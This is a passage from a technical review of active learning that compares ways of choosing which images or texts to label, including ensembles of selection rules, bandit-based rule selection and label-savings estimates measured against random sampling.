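At the low budget, MaxHerding alone achieves nearly all of Uncertainty Herding's gain, so adding uncertainty helps little. The main advantage of Uncertainty Herding is that users don't have to guess whether their budget counts as low. Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between the table's columns by hand, so the table is better evidence that the ranking of the rules changes with budget than of the budget at which it changes.

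Core-set's very poor result at the high budget conflicts with a result from Yehuda and colleagues, who found that core-set beat random sampling when they used it to choose 5,000 examples to label after choosing the first 5,000 at random. The random start may have helped by providing plenty of ordinary examples alongside the outliers that core-set selects.

### What pretrained features change

Projects today rarely have to train an image network from scratch. In *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) trained only a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained network that they left unchanged. They added an average of one label per class in each round. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they first clustered the features and labelled the image nearest the centre of each cluster. Those 100 labels gave 72.4% accuracy,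 24.4 points more than labelling 100 random images. A hundred random images miss about 37 of the classes, which probably explains much of the gap. When all later labels were chosen at random, the advantage shrank to 0.4 points by the eighth round.

Gupte and colleagues dispute that uncertainty selection fails at low budgets. Their CIFAR-100 results support this for margin selection but not for entropy selection. After four rounds, margin had reached 84.0% accuracy, random sampling 82.5% and entropy 78.8%. Entropy also counts probability spread over classes that are very unlikely to be correct, which may matter more with 100 classes. These three methods started from the same clustered first batch, while TypiClust chose its own and reached 86.8%.

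Good features matter even more for rules that measure distances. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) tested TypiClust on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with features from several self-supervised methods. TypiClust barely beat random sampling with one method's features but passed 50% accuracy with another's, using the same number of labels. A project therefore has to choose its features as carefully as its selection rule, usually before it has any labels to test them with.

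A pretrained model can also provide useful uncertainty estimates before any data is labeled. *SUGFW+* (2026) takes a pretrained model that outlines objects in images, applies it to medical scans without further training, and uses the model's uncertainty about each region to decide which scans to label.

Most of these results come from images. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) applied the same idea to text, using a language model's pretraining task to choose the first examples. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) tested rules on 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts on 20 topics, with 100 labels per step, or about five per topic. Core-set and BADGE stayed competitive with the paper's new rule, while entropy and random sampling generally did worse. So entropy seems to be weak on text too, but core-set may not be.

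### The best rule changes during a run

Machnio and colleagues tried to find out when the order of the rules changes. They tracked several measures through each run, such as how closely the labelled examples match the pool and how much the newest batch reduces the model's error, and looked for points where the trends bend. Typical examples worked best before the first change, coverage did well between the two, and uncertainty worked best after the second:

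| Image set | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 labels (500 per class) | 8,300 (830 per class) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,700 (67 per class) | 37,900 (379 per class) |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained features | 700 (7 per class) | 11,000 (110 per class) |

A project with a few dozen labels per class and no pretrained features would stay in the first phase and could use TypiClust or MaxHerding throughout. With pretrained features, the best rule first changes at about seven labels per class, so even a small project may need more than one. The ALTO project on online violence, for example, selected its first batch by clustering and added uncertainty sampling later.

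The comparison by Machnio and colleagues is less favourable to Uncertainty Herding than the paper that introduced it. TypiClust was ahead in the early phase, and Uncertainty Herding rose only later. So a formula that blends both aims isn't clearly the best choice at every budget.

Machnio and colleagues also switched from TypiClust to core-set to uncertainty selection at the change points they had found, which worked better than keeping one rule throughout. But they found those points from completed runs, which a project still buying labels doesn't have. *Cleaning the Pool* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2025) uses several rules together in every round, because picking the wrong one may give worse results than random sampling.

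## How can the votes of several selection rules be combined?

The simplest method has each rule rank the whole pool, turns the ranks into points, and labels the example with the most points. The counting formula seems to matter less than the choice of rules. Combining rules helps most when they make mistakes on different examples, but several published ensembles consist mostly of rules that measure the same thing.

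### Three ways to count votes

Tran, Ong and Wolf (2018), in *Combining active learning suggestions*, borrowed three counting methods from the theory of elections. They illustrate them with three rules that rank a pool of four examples:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | B | A | C | D |
| Rule 2 | A | C | B | D |
| Rule 3 | B | D | C | A |

Borda count gives the last example in each ranking one point, the next one up two points, and so on, and then adds the points. The geometric mean multiplies them instead. (It also rescales the points and takes a root, but this doesn't change the order.)

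| Example | Points | Sum (Borda) | Product (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 1 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 4, 2, 4 | **10** | **32** |
| C | 2, 3, 2 | 7 | 12 |
| D | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 3 |

B wins either way, but multiplying erases A's lead over C, because rule 3 ranks A last. In a large pool, one low rank can hurt an example far more when points are multiplied. Suppose two rules rank an example first out of 10,000 and a third ranks it last. Its points add up to 20,001, which beats any example that averages fewer than 6,667 points. Their product is 100 million, which loses to an example with 465 points from each rule, even though all three rules rank that example in the bottom 5% of the pool. Multiplying gives every rule a near-veto, which is dangerous if one of the rules is bad.

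The Schulze method compares examples in pairs. Two of the three rules rank B above A, two rank B above C, and all three rank B above D. B therefore wins every pairwise contest, and the Schulze method always selects such an example if there is one. Borda count sometimes doesn't. (The published table credits D with a strength of 2 against A, though only one rule ranks D higher. B wins regardless.)

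Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose three rules rank the examples A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, giving each chain the strength of its weakest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has a strength of 5 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 4. A therefore wins overall. The method's computing time grows with the cube of the pool size, so a pool of 10,000 examples needs about a trillion steps per label, whereas Borda count only has to sort a few lists.

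### A test that ended in a tie

Tran and colleagues compared 17 ways of choosing examples on 12 datasets, which ranged from 150 iris flowers to 2.8 million objects in a sky survey. They tested random sampling, eight single rules, the three voting methods, four bandit algorithms, and a baseline that picks a rule at random each time. The bandit algorithms also use one rule at a time, but they try to learn which rules improve the model most. Every run started with labels for ten randomly chosen examples and then added one label at a time. Each combination used six rules: random sampling, least confidence, margin, entropy, and two scores from a committee of seven models.

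Voting and bandits performed equally well. Including a weak rule, committee KL, did not hurt performance. That rule barely beat random sampling on most of the datasets, but it was the best single rule on one, where the task was to classify blocks of a page layout. A project that drops a rule for being weak on average may therefore lose the best rule for its own data.

Tran and colleagues recommend Borda count or the geometric mean for practical reasons. Their bandits learned from accuracy on a separate labelled set of up to 20,000 examples, and a project that can get only 100 labels has no such set.

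The tie is weaker evidence for voting than it looks, because least confidence, margin, entropy and the committee's margin all did about equally well on their own, so combining them could neither help nor hurt much. Six of the datasets have only two classes, where least confidence, margin and entropy are equivalent, as *Ocean Data Quality Assessment through Outlier Detection-enhanced Active Learning* (2023) notes. On those datasets, three of the six votes were identical, and the weak rule cast only one. Still, a team that can't tell in advance which of these rules is best seems to lose little by combining them.

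### Adding ranks in batches

Tran and colleagues requested labels one at a time, but adding ranks can work much worse when labels are requested in batches. In *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions*, Jung, Salehi and Schmeink (2026) added the ranks from pairs of rules and selected the top 800 images per round from random draws of 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. On average, the rank sums were significantly more accurate than a single rule in 10% of rounds, compared with 23% for random sampling. The rank sums also did clearly worse than the rules they combined.

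One reason is that sums favour compromise. An example that both rules rank 100th beats one that one rule ranks 1st and the other 250th, even if neither rule alone would have picked the first. Another reason is that the highest sums often belong to near-duplicates. The rules that Jung and colleagues list for these pairs all measure uncertainty, so neither rule in a pair could correct the other's tendency to pick similar images.

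Applying two rules in sequence worked better. The first rule shortlisted twice as many examples as the batch needed, and the second picked half of them. On CIFAR-10, BALD followed by a diversity rule had an average winning rate of 52%, and core-set followed by BALD had 50%. On heart recordings, core-set followed by BALD had only 9%, because core-set alone had only 5%. The second rule can choose only from the first rule's shortlist, so a poor first rule can make the pair perform badly.

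### Best rank or most votes

Alatrush, Alsarra and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Active Learning with Ensemble Strategies*, tested two ways of combining shortlists. Each rule lists its top k examples. Ensemble Union scores an example by its best position on any list:

union score(x) = the highest value of k − rank(x) on any list.

Ensemble Intersection counts the lists that contain the example, and uses positions only to break ties:

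votes(x) = the number of lists that contain x

tie-break(x) = the sum of k + 1 − rank(x) over those lists.

Suppose k is 10. Example X is first on one list and absent from the others, while example Y is ninth on three lists. Ensemble Union ranks X higher, with a score of 9 to Y's 1. Ensemble Intersection ranks Y higher, with three votes to X's one. Despite its name, Ensemble Intersection can select an example that isn't on every list.

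Alatrush and colleagues trained eight English and two Spanish language models to sort sentences from United Nations documents into five classes, such as verbal conflict and material cooperation. Each model had 5,581 training sentences available. The researchers started with labels for 1% of the sentences and stopped at about 20.6%. They added 10 labels per round for 110 rounds with the single rules and Ensemble Intersection, and 50 per round for 22 rounds with Ensemble Union. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

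Performance here is the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the true positives it finds. These are the averages of the published scores over the ten models:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 71.6 |
| Core-set | 73.0 |
| Dropout variance | 73.6 |
| Entropy | 73.6 |
| Least confidence | 73.8 |
| Margin | 74.0 |
| Ensemble Intersection | 74.4 |
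| Ensemble Union | **75.1** |
| Training on all the labels | 76.8 |

Ensemble Union beat margin, the best single rule on average, by just over one point. For each of the ten models, the better of the two ensembles also beat that model's best single rule, by between 0.03 and 2.33 points. But both the ensemble and the single rule in that comparison were chosen after the results were known, which no project can do. Taken separately, Ensemble Intersection did worse than the best single rule for four models, and Ensemble Union did worse for one.

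In Alatrush and colleagues' results, an ensemble beat full training for only one model in ten, although they write that models trained on the selected fraction often match or exceed models trained on all the data. Training on a fifth of the labels still came within two points of full training on average, which is a good result.

The smaller gaps are hard to trust because the paper doesn't report how much results varied across the three seeds. It also reports each method's best score during a run, and the best of many scores is more likely to be high by chance. Alatrush and colleagues tested the models every five rounds, so most methods' best scores were picked from 22 tests. If Ensemble Union followed the same schedule, its best score was picked from only four, so this bias probably put it at a disadvantage.

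Batch size also confounds the comparison. Ensemble Union retrained its model a fifth as often, which would normally be a disadvantage, but the study didn't test margin selection with batches of 50, so it can't separate the effect of voting from the effect of larger batches. The final budget is about 230 labels per class, far more than a low-budget project would have.

### When the voters share their mistakes

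Four of the five rules in this ensemble measure uncertainty, and their average scores lie within about 0.3 points of one another. The fifth, core-set, selects for diversity. Under Ensemble Intersection, an example that only core-set selects has one vote and ranks below any example that two uncertainty rules select, so core-set probably had almost no influence. Under Ensemble Union, it could fill up to a fifth of each batch, which may partly explain why Ensemble Union did better.

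A simple model shows how much correlation costs. Suppose each of M rules gives an example a score equal to its true value plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average score has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Averaging five rules with independent errors cuts the variance to 20% of a single rule's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance only falls to 84%, and adding more similarly correlated rules can't reduce it below 80%.

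A majority vote also helps less when the rules tend to make the same errors. If each of five rules has a 60% chance of picking the more useful of two examples, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If four of the rules always agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the fifth rule can never change the result.

Voting can also be less accurate than the rules it combines. If five independent rules are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time. This is a danger when labels are few. In the low-budget CIFAR-10 results of Bae and colleagues, entropy, margin and core-set all did worse than random sampling, so an ensemble built mostly from them would be a poor choice for a first batch.

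In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran 28 implementations of selection rules on 92 datasets. The results of all but a few uncertainty rules correlated strongly. Most pairs of rules of any kind were at least 80% similar in the examples they selected over a whole run. That figure probably overstates the overlap within a batch, because the same measure gave 100% for two versions of random sampling.

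However, Gonsior and colleagues found that rules of the same category were not generally similar. Two implementations of one rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 44.5%, and the choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of rule. To get independent votes, a project should therefore compare the batches its own code selects instead of relying on the rules' names.

Voting should help when each rule does better than random sampling and the rules make different mistakes. But two rules can disagree without either being mistaken. One may select typical examples and the other uncertain ones, and both kinds may be worth labelling. Averaging their ranks favours examples that both rules rank in the middle, and a majority vote may leave out the best examples of each kind.

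### Keeping whatever any rule selects

REFINE, the method that Huseljic and colleagues propose in *Cleaning the Pool*, is built around this second kind of disagreement. It combines eight rules, including margin, BADGE, TypiClust and Uncertainty Herding, and works as follows in each round of labelling:

1. Take a random 40% of the candidates, which at first are the whole unlabelled pool, and have one rule pick a full batch from them.
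2. Do this ten times for each rule, with a new random draw each time.
3. Keep every example that appears in at least one of these 80 batches and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until five rounds of filtering are complete.
5. Use Uncertainty Herding to pick the final batch from the survivors, so that the labelled examples cover the survivors well, with extra weight on the uncertain ones.

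Without the random draws, a rule such as margin would pick the same batch ten times. REFINE needs no reward or labelled test set, and it doesn't learn which rule is best.

Step 3 takes the union of the batches. Huseljic and colleagues reject the intersection because it discards examples that only one rule rates as valuable and can leave almost nothing. If two unrelated rules each select 10 examples from a pool of 10,000, their batches share 0.01 examples on average. A strict intersection therefore produces a usable batch only when the rules are closely related, which is when combining them helps least.

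The results of Alatrush and colleagues support the same conclusion, subject to the caveat about batch size. Ensemble Union beat Ensemble Intersection for six of the ten models, by between 0.81 and 3.35 points. Ensemble Intersection won for the other four, by at most 0.11 points.

A union has the opposite weakness, since one bad rule can keep the examples it ranks highest in the pool. REFINE uses repeated filtering and a final coverage step to limit this problem. An outlier that survives the filtering covers few of the other remaining examples, so the coverage step is unlikely to pick it.

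### How likely a good example is to survive

Let p be the chance that a rule picks an example when the random draw includes it, taking whichever rule gives the highest chance. With a draw of share α and J batches per rule, Huseljic and colleagues prove that

chance of surviving one round ≥ 1 − (1 − αp)ᴶ.

With α = 0.4, J = 10 and p = 0.9, each batch has a 36% chance of including the example. The chance that all ten batches miss it is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%, so it has at least a 98.8% chance of surviving the round. If p stays at 0.9, it has at least a 94% chance of surviving all five rounds.

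Few examples have a p that high. With batches of ten, margin selection picks the 18th most uncertain example only if the draw includes at most nine of the 17 ranked above it, which gives a p of about 0.91. For the 25th, p is about 0.49, and the guarantee over five rounds drops to about 55%. Another rule may still select the example, but the bound does not include that possibility.

A second bound limits the survival of useless examples. If no rule has more than a chance ε of picking an example that is in its draw, then with M rules and R rounds,

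chance of surviving every round ≤ (1 − (1 − αε)ᴹᴶ)ᴿ.

Huseljic and colleagues calculate that with three rules and ε = 0.05, fewer than 2% of such examples stay in the pool. But REFINE uses eight rules, for which the same formula gives 33%. Each added rule gives every example, good or bad, another chance to stay.

The bound becomes strict when ε is small. With eight rules and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.16%. But ε tends to rise as the pool shrinks. Once 500 candidates remain, each rule picks 10 out of 200, so even an average candidate has a 5% chance per batch.

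Huseljic and colleagues also prove that filtering never lowers the average value of the candidates. The proof assumes that every rule is at least as likely to pick a more valuable example as a less valuable one. If that were true, the rules would rank the examples similarly, and there would be little reason to combine them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for REFINE than the theorem is.

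### REFINE in practice

Huseljic and colleagues tuned REFINE's settings on CIFAR-10 and then left that dataset out of the main comparison. They tested it on five other image datasets with three pretrained networks, training only a final layer, and ran each combination ten times. The method with the larger area under its learning curve won the run, so accuracy counted throughout the run.

| Rival | Share of runs that REFINE won |
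|---|---|
| Uncertainty Herding | 80% |
| BAIT | 85% |
| AutoAL | 97% |
| TCM | 98% |
| TAILOR | 100% |
| SelectAL | 100% |

BAIT is a single rule that picks examples expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. The last four rivals are rule ensembles that learn or plan which rules to use. On four of the five image sets, the runs started with about one label per class and ended with 21 or fewer, so this is evidence about small budgets. Every run began with a random batch, so the experiments did not test how to choose the first labels.

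Win rates don't measure how large the wins were. On CIFAR-100, filtering the pool before applying another method raised the area under that method's learning curve by 0.7% to 5.4%, and methods that were already strong gained least. REFINE probably beats Uncertainty Herding often, but by a small margin.

Most of the benefit also seems to come from taking the union once, with further rounds of filtering adding a little. To isolate the effect of filtering, Huseljic and colleagues picked examples at random from the filtered pool. On CIFAR-10, this improved on ordinary random sampling by 3.0% after one round and by 3.7% after five. On Snacks, a set of food photographs, the improvements were 6.9% and 7.8%.

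Filtering can also help a rule that performs poorly by itself. On a set of environmental sounds, core-set did considerably worse than random sampling. When Huseljic and colleagues first filtered the pool with eight other rules, core-set's accuracy rose by up to 10% and surpassed random sampling. A likely reason is that those rules had removed many of the outliers that core-set tends to pick.

REFINE did less well on Dopanim, a set of photographs of animals that look alike, when it used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. Its accuracy dipped at around 350 labels, when three of its eight rules were doing the same as random sampling or worse. In a separate test on the same data, though, REFINE combined three weak rules with one strong rule, and its accuracy stayed close to the strong rule's. So weak rules can lower REFINE's accuracy, but how much seems to depend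 on which examples they select.

Correlated rules are a problem here too. Huseljic and colleagues warn that if all the rules favour diversity, the filtered pool will have the same bias, and they recommend a small set of established rules that complement each other. Their own ensemble favours typical examples, so they chose a final step that gives more weight to uncertain ones.

Batch size affects how much REFINE can filter. With batches of 200 from Tiny ImageNet, the first round discarded nothing, and 47% of the starting candidates survived all five rounds. With batches of ten from CIFAR-10, about 5% survived.

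The extra computing time is modest for a project that pays people for labels. Halfway through a CIFAR-100 run, choosing a batch took about ten minutes and training took about eight. Huseljic and colleagues estimate that running eight processes in parallel would cut the selection time to under three minutes.

### How much room is left

*BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a combination of rules could do if the choice among their batches were nearly perfect. Its selector collects 100 candidate batches from ten rules, trains the model's last layer on each batch with the true labels, and keeps the batch that gives the highest test accuracy. No real project could use this selector, because it needs the true labels for every candidate batch before choosing which one to label.

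With this judge, batches from every rule won at some point, and no rule was best throughout. On ImageNet, with one of the two pretrained networks, the selector gained about twice as much over random sampling as the best ordinary rule. A practical method could not close some of that gap, because the selector uses hidden labels and picks whichever of 100 batches happens to score best on the same test set that measures its success. Two of its ten rules also use the true labels to form clusters, and their batches won most often early in a run.

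Adding weaker rules did almost no harm here too. On Dopanim, the average accuracy over a run rose from 75.2% when all candidate batches were random to 76.4% with seven ordinary rules added, and to 76.5% with the two that use labels. No added rule lowered it by more than 0.03 percentage points. But this judge can reject a bad rule's batches every time, whereas Borda count, majority voting and REFINE give each rule the same weight in every round, regardless of its past performance.

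## Can a system learn which selection rule to trust?

A system probably can't learn which selection rules to trust with a small label budget. It needs feedback on whether each rule's choices improved the model, and a hundred labels give too little feedback to tell a good rule from a lucky one. Some learned weightings have matched the best of the rules they combined, but the clearest successes with neural networks took thousands of labels.

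### The missing reward

Most of these systems treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler with a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines, whose payouts are unknown, must divide them between trying every machine and returning to the one that has paid best. Here each selection rule is a machine, and each pull obtains a label for an example the rule picked. The payout should be the improvement in the model.

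A small project has no labelled test set to measure that improvement. Even with a hundred test labels, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and one more training label usually changes accuracy by far less. Bandit methods therefore use a substitute reward that needs no extra labels.

*Online Choice of Active Learning Algorithms* (Baram, El Yaniv and Luz, 2004) used the entropy of the model's predicted labels across the unlabelled pool as the reward. This reward is highest when the model predicts every class equally often, so it penalises a model that puts nearly everything in one class. The paper's method, COMB, did almost as well as the best of its three rules, and sometimes better. But if only 10% of the pool is positive, a perfect model gets a reward of 0.47 bits, while a model that labels half the pool positive gets 1 bit, even though it is wrong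 about at least 40% of the examples.

Hsu and Lin (2015), in *Active Learning by Learning*, wanted a reward closer to accuracy itself. Their method, ALBL, checks the model's predictions on the examples it has drawn so far. Those examples are a biased sample, because the rules favour some kinds over others, so ALBL divides each correct prediction by q, the chance that the example had of being drawn. With n examples in the data and τ rounds so far,

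estimated accuracy = (1/(nτ)) × the sum of 1/q over the correct predictions.

Hsu and Lin prove that this estimate is right on average for a model fixed in advance. ALBL applies it to a model trained on the same labels used to compute it, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

The estimate is also very noisy. Suppose there are 200 examples and four rules, each with a 25% chance of being used. One rule picks at random, so every example has at least a 0.25/200, or 0.00125, chance of being picked. If two other rules both suggest example X, its chance is about 0.501. A correct prediction on an example that only the random rule could have picked counts about 400 times as much as one on X. After 20 rounds, roughly five random picks determine nearly the whole estimate, and each correct one adds 0.2. If there are seven random picks and the model gets them all right, its estimated accuracy is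 140%.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the budget is 100 labels, ALBL draws X, and the reward comes out at 0.7. Rules A and B suggested X, rule C suggested something else, and the fourth rule is the random one. The update goes like this:

1. Divide the reward by the chance of drawing X: 0.7/0.501 = 1.40. A and B are each credited with 1.40 and C with nothing. The random rule gets 0.007, because it had a 1-in-200 chance of picking X.
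2. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(0.029 × credit). The weights of A and B rise from 1 to 1.042, and the other two barely change.
3. Turn the weights into probabilities, keeping each rule above a minimum of 5.9%. A and B go from 25% to 25.4%, and the other two drop to 24.6%.

The 0.029 and the 5.9% are the standard settings of the underlying bandit algorithm for four rules and 100 rounds. (The example leaves out a bonus that the algorithm gives to rules with low probabilities.)

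Suppose the reward is always one percentage point higher when ALBL uses rule A. Over 100 rounds, this raises A's weight by only about 3% relative to the others. Chance has a much bigger effect. The reward is the accuracy of the whole model, so a rule gets credit whenever ALBL uses it, even if its latest example taught the model nothing. If the rules suggest different examples, ALBL's random choices of which rule to use typically change the ratio between two rules' weights by a factor of about 1.8 over the same 100 rounds. Bigger steps would speed up learning but also amplify the effect of chance.

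ALBL still did well in Hsu and Lin's experiments, which used six small datasets, four rules and a simple classifier. In 42 comparisons with whichever rule was best at that point in the labelling, it won three, tied 37 and lost two. It won 25 comparisons with the worst rule and tied 17. ALBL already matched or beat the best rule after labelling 5% of the pool, when it was probably still choosing each rule with nearly equal probability. The benefit at that stage seems to come mostly from mixing the rules rather than from learning which to trust.

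A later test with neural networks supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, found that ALBL performed about as well as choosing rules at random on all ten of their image sets. They attribute this to ALBL's reward, which depends on the network's accuracy on its training examples. A large network's accuracy on those examples is close to 100% whichever rule picked them.

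### Rewarding class balance

Zhang and colleagues' own method, TAILOR, rewards rules for finding examples of classes that have few labels. When each example belongs to one class, the reward for a label is

1 / (number of classes × labels already collected for that class).

Suppose a common class has 90 labels and a rare class has 10. The reward for a new common label is 1/(2 × 90), or about 0.006, and the reward for a new rare one is 1/(2 × 10), or 0.05. In the latest batch, rules A and B each picked 20 examples. Four of A's were rare, and one of B's was. TAILOR starts every rule with a count of one for each class, so A's counts are now 17 common and 5 rare, and B's are 20 and 2.

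For each place in the next batch, TAILOR uses these counts to draw a plausible share of rare examples for each rule, then picks the rule with the higher expected reward. Rule A would get about 90% of the places. One batch of 40 labels changes the weighting far more than one ALBL update does, because every label is direct evidence of which classes a rule finds. TAILOR also shrinks old counts by 10% per round, in case a rule starts finding different classes.

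On nine of the ten image sets, TAILOR was about as accurate as its best candidate rule, or more accurate. The exception was Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, where TAILOR collected more balanced labels than least-confidence selection but produced a less accurate model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger classes still needed more examples. If so, the reward worked as designed, but class balance was the wrong goal for this dataset.

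These were large projects, with 10 or 20 batches of at least 500 labels, and all ten image sets had classes of unequal size. When classes are equally common, most rules probably find them in similar proportions, so this reward differs little between rules. This may partly explain why TAILOR did worse than REFINE, which gives all its rules equal weight, in every run.

Adding more rules also slows the learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rule is worth including even if it works well on only a quarter of problems. But their guarantee caps the average reward lost per label at a level that grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of rules to rounds, so four times as many rules need about four times as many rounds to keep the same cap.

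### Switching at a planned point

When a project has too few rounds to learn which rule to trust, its team can set the order of the rules in advance. In *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, Doucet, Estermann and colleagues (2024) propose TCM, which starts with TypiClust and then switches to margin selection. They chose when to switch using CIFAR-10 and kept the same timing for CIFAR-100 and a set of skin-lesion photographs. TCM did consistently well across budgets, and it beat both of the rules it combines on some versions of the datasets with unequal class sizes. Each result averages only three runs.

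It's hard to know when to switch. Doucet and colleagues recommend about 20 labels per class, but with their smallest budgets they switched after about three. Machnio and colleagues, who also used pretrained features, found that uncertainty selection became the best choice on CIFAR-100 only after about 110 labels per class. A project with a budget of 30 labels per class could therefore reasonably switch early, switch late or not switch at all.

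SelectAL, the method proposed in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, tries to find the moment from the labels already bought. It removes some of them and measures the damage:

1. Make three copies of the labelled set.
2. Remove about 5% of the labels from each copy, with at least one from every class. Remove the most typical examples from the first copy, the least typical from the second, and random ones from the third.
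3. Train a model on each copy and compare their accuracy.
4. If losing typical examples hurt most, use a low-budget rule such as ProbCover for the next batch. If losing atypical ones hurt most, use a high-budget rule such as BADGE. Otherwise, pick at random.

The removal step can't use a rule that depends on the labels. When the researchers removed examples chosen by BADGE, they always did less damage than when they removed random ones, perhaps because the model had already learned what it could from the BADGE examples.

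SelectAL chose well in the published tests, which trained networks from scratch. With 200 labels from CIFAR-10, it reached 35.1% accuracy, the same as ProbCover and 3.3 points above random sampling. With 8,000 labels, it chose random sampling, and hardly any rule did clearly better. With 30,000 labels, it reached 88.1%, the same as BADGE and 0.9 points above random sampling.

The test works least well when there are few labels. With one label per class, removing one from each class leaves nothing to train on. SelectAL also measures accuracy on 1% of the labels at a time, which is a single example if there are 100, so it needs many repetitions. Doucet and colleagues think projects with pretrained features can skip the test, because the switch always comes early with those features.

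*AutoAL* (2024) replaces the choice between rules with adjustable weights. Gradient descent can tune these weights because a mixture such as 70% margin and 30% core-set can change gradually, whereas a choice between the two rules can't. To tune them, AutoAL trains two neural networks, SearchNet and FitNet, together in a nested optimisation. The paper reports that AutoAL consistently beat its baselines on natural and medical images. However, gradient descent still needs labels, so the shortage of feedback remains. REFINE also beat AutoAL in almost every run.

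### How far real rules fall short

BoSS judges candidate batches by their hidden labels, so no project can use it, but it gives a rough ceiling for all these methods and can show where better choices would help most. Huseljic and colleagues divided each run of 20 rounds into three stages and averaged the accuracy within each. The table gives BoSS's lead over the best ordinary rule at each stage, in percentage points, using features from DINOv2:

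| Image set | Classes | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Dopanim | 15 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Food101 | 101 | **6.7** | **2.9** | 2.1 |
| Average of all ten sets | | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The gap is widest early on, during about the first seven labels per class for most of these sets. On Food101, which contains photographs of dishes, the best ordinary rule gained 3.8 points over random sampling at this stage and BoSS gained 10.5. A real project would fall further behind BoSS, because it couldn't know the best ordinary rule in each cell until afterwards.

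The table only partly supports Huseljic and colleagues' conclusion that there is most to gain on large problems with many classes. Flowers102 has 102 classes but almost no gap after the early stage, when accuracy is already close to 99%. The largest late gap is on Dopanim, which has 15 classes of similar-looking animals. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes.

Some of the early gap comes from the two candidate rules that use true labels to form clusters. Without them, BoSS did about as well on CIFAR-10 but worse in the early rounds on CIFAR-100 and Food101, where it caught up by the end of the run.

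BoSS's choices also cast doubt on a single planned switch. When Huseljic and colleagues limited it to random sampling, TypiClust and margin on CIFAR-100 and Food101, it mostly used TypiClust for the first three rounds, or about three labels per class, which fits TCM's early switch. After that it kept mixing all three instead of settling on margin. With the full set of ten rules, it picked random batches more often towards the end, possibly because many batches give nearly the same accuracy by then, so chance decides which one is selected.

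### When the reward is wrong

Errors in the reward do harm mainly when they favour one rule, because an error that affects every rule equally leaves their ranking unchanged. On Hsu and Lin's heart-disease data, COMB's entropy reward tracked true accuracy poorly, plain training accuracy overestimated it while labels were few, and both led to worse models than ALBL's reward did. On their diabetes data, all three rewards tracked accuracy closely, and the resulting models were about equally good.

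Huseljic and colleagues ran a similar test in which BoSS used a trained model's imperfect predictions instead of the true labels to evaluate selections. This made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but it made the selection worse on a set of texture photographs that suited the pretrained features less well.

None of these experiments involved a labeller whose mistakes favour a particular rule, but such mistakes would mislead TAILOR. In the earlier example, rule B picked 19 common examples and one rare one. If the labeller wrongly marks four of the common ones as rare, B appears to have found five rare examples to A's four. TAILOR would then give B more of the next batch and request more of the labels that this labeller gets wrong. The reward for the rare class falls as its count grows, which slows the shift towards B but doesn't correct it. Under Borda count, wrong labels can still mislead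 any rule that relies on the model, but they can't change the weight of each rule's vote.

An attacker might need to change very few labels to steer the weighting. In ALBL, the obvious targets are the random picks, since a handful of them determine most of the estimated accuracy. TAILOR's counts shrink over time, which offers some protection over a long run, but in a ten-round project, a label from the first batch still has 43% of its original weight when the last batch is chosen.

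## Do the label savings survive a fair comparison with random sampling?

Many of the label savings disappear in a fair comparison. In large benchmarks, most selection rules do about as well as random sampling, and even the good ones often gain so little that a few lucky runs can hide the gain or produce a false one. Savings are more dependable when some classes are rare, and they matter more when each label is expensive.

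### From two learning curves to a label saving

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of labels grows. To calculate a label saving, take the error that a selection rule reaches with n labels and find the number of random labels, m, that gives the same error. Then

label saving = 1 − n/m.

Suppose random sampling gives an error of 0.5 × n^(−0.25), which is 8.9% with 1,000 labels. If a selection rule brings the error down to 7.9% with 1,000 labels, random sampling needs about 610 more labels to catch up. The saving is then 1 − 1,000/1,610, or 38%. Small changes in the error make a big difference to this figure:

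| Advantage at 1,000 labels | Random labels needed to match it | Label saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1,260 | 21% |
| 1 point | 1,610 | 38% |
| 1.5 points | 2,090 | 52% |

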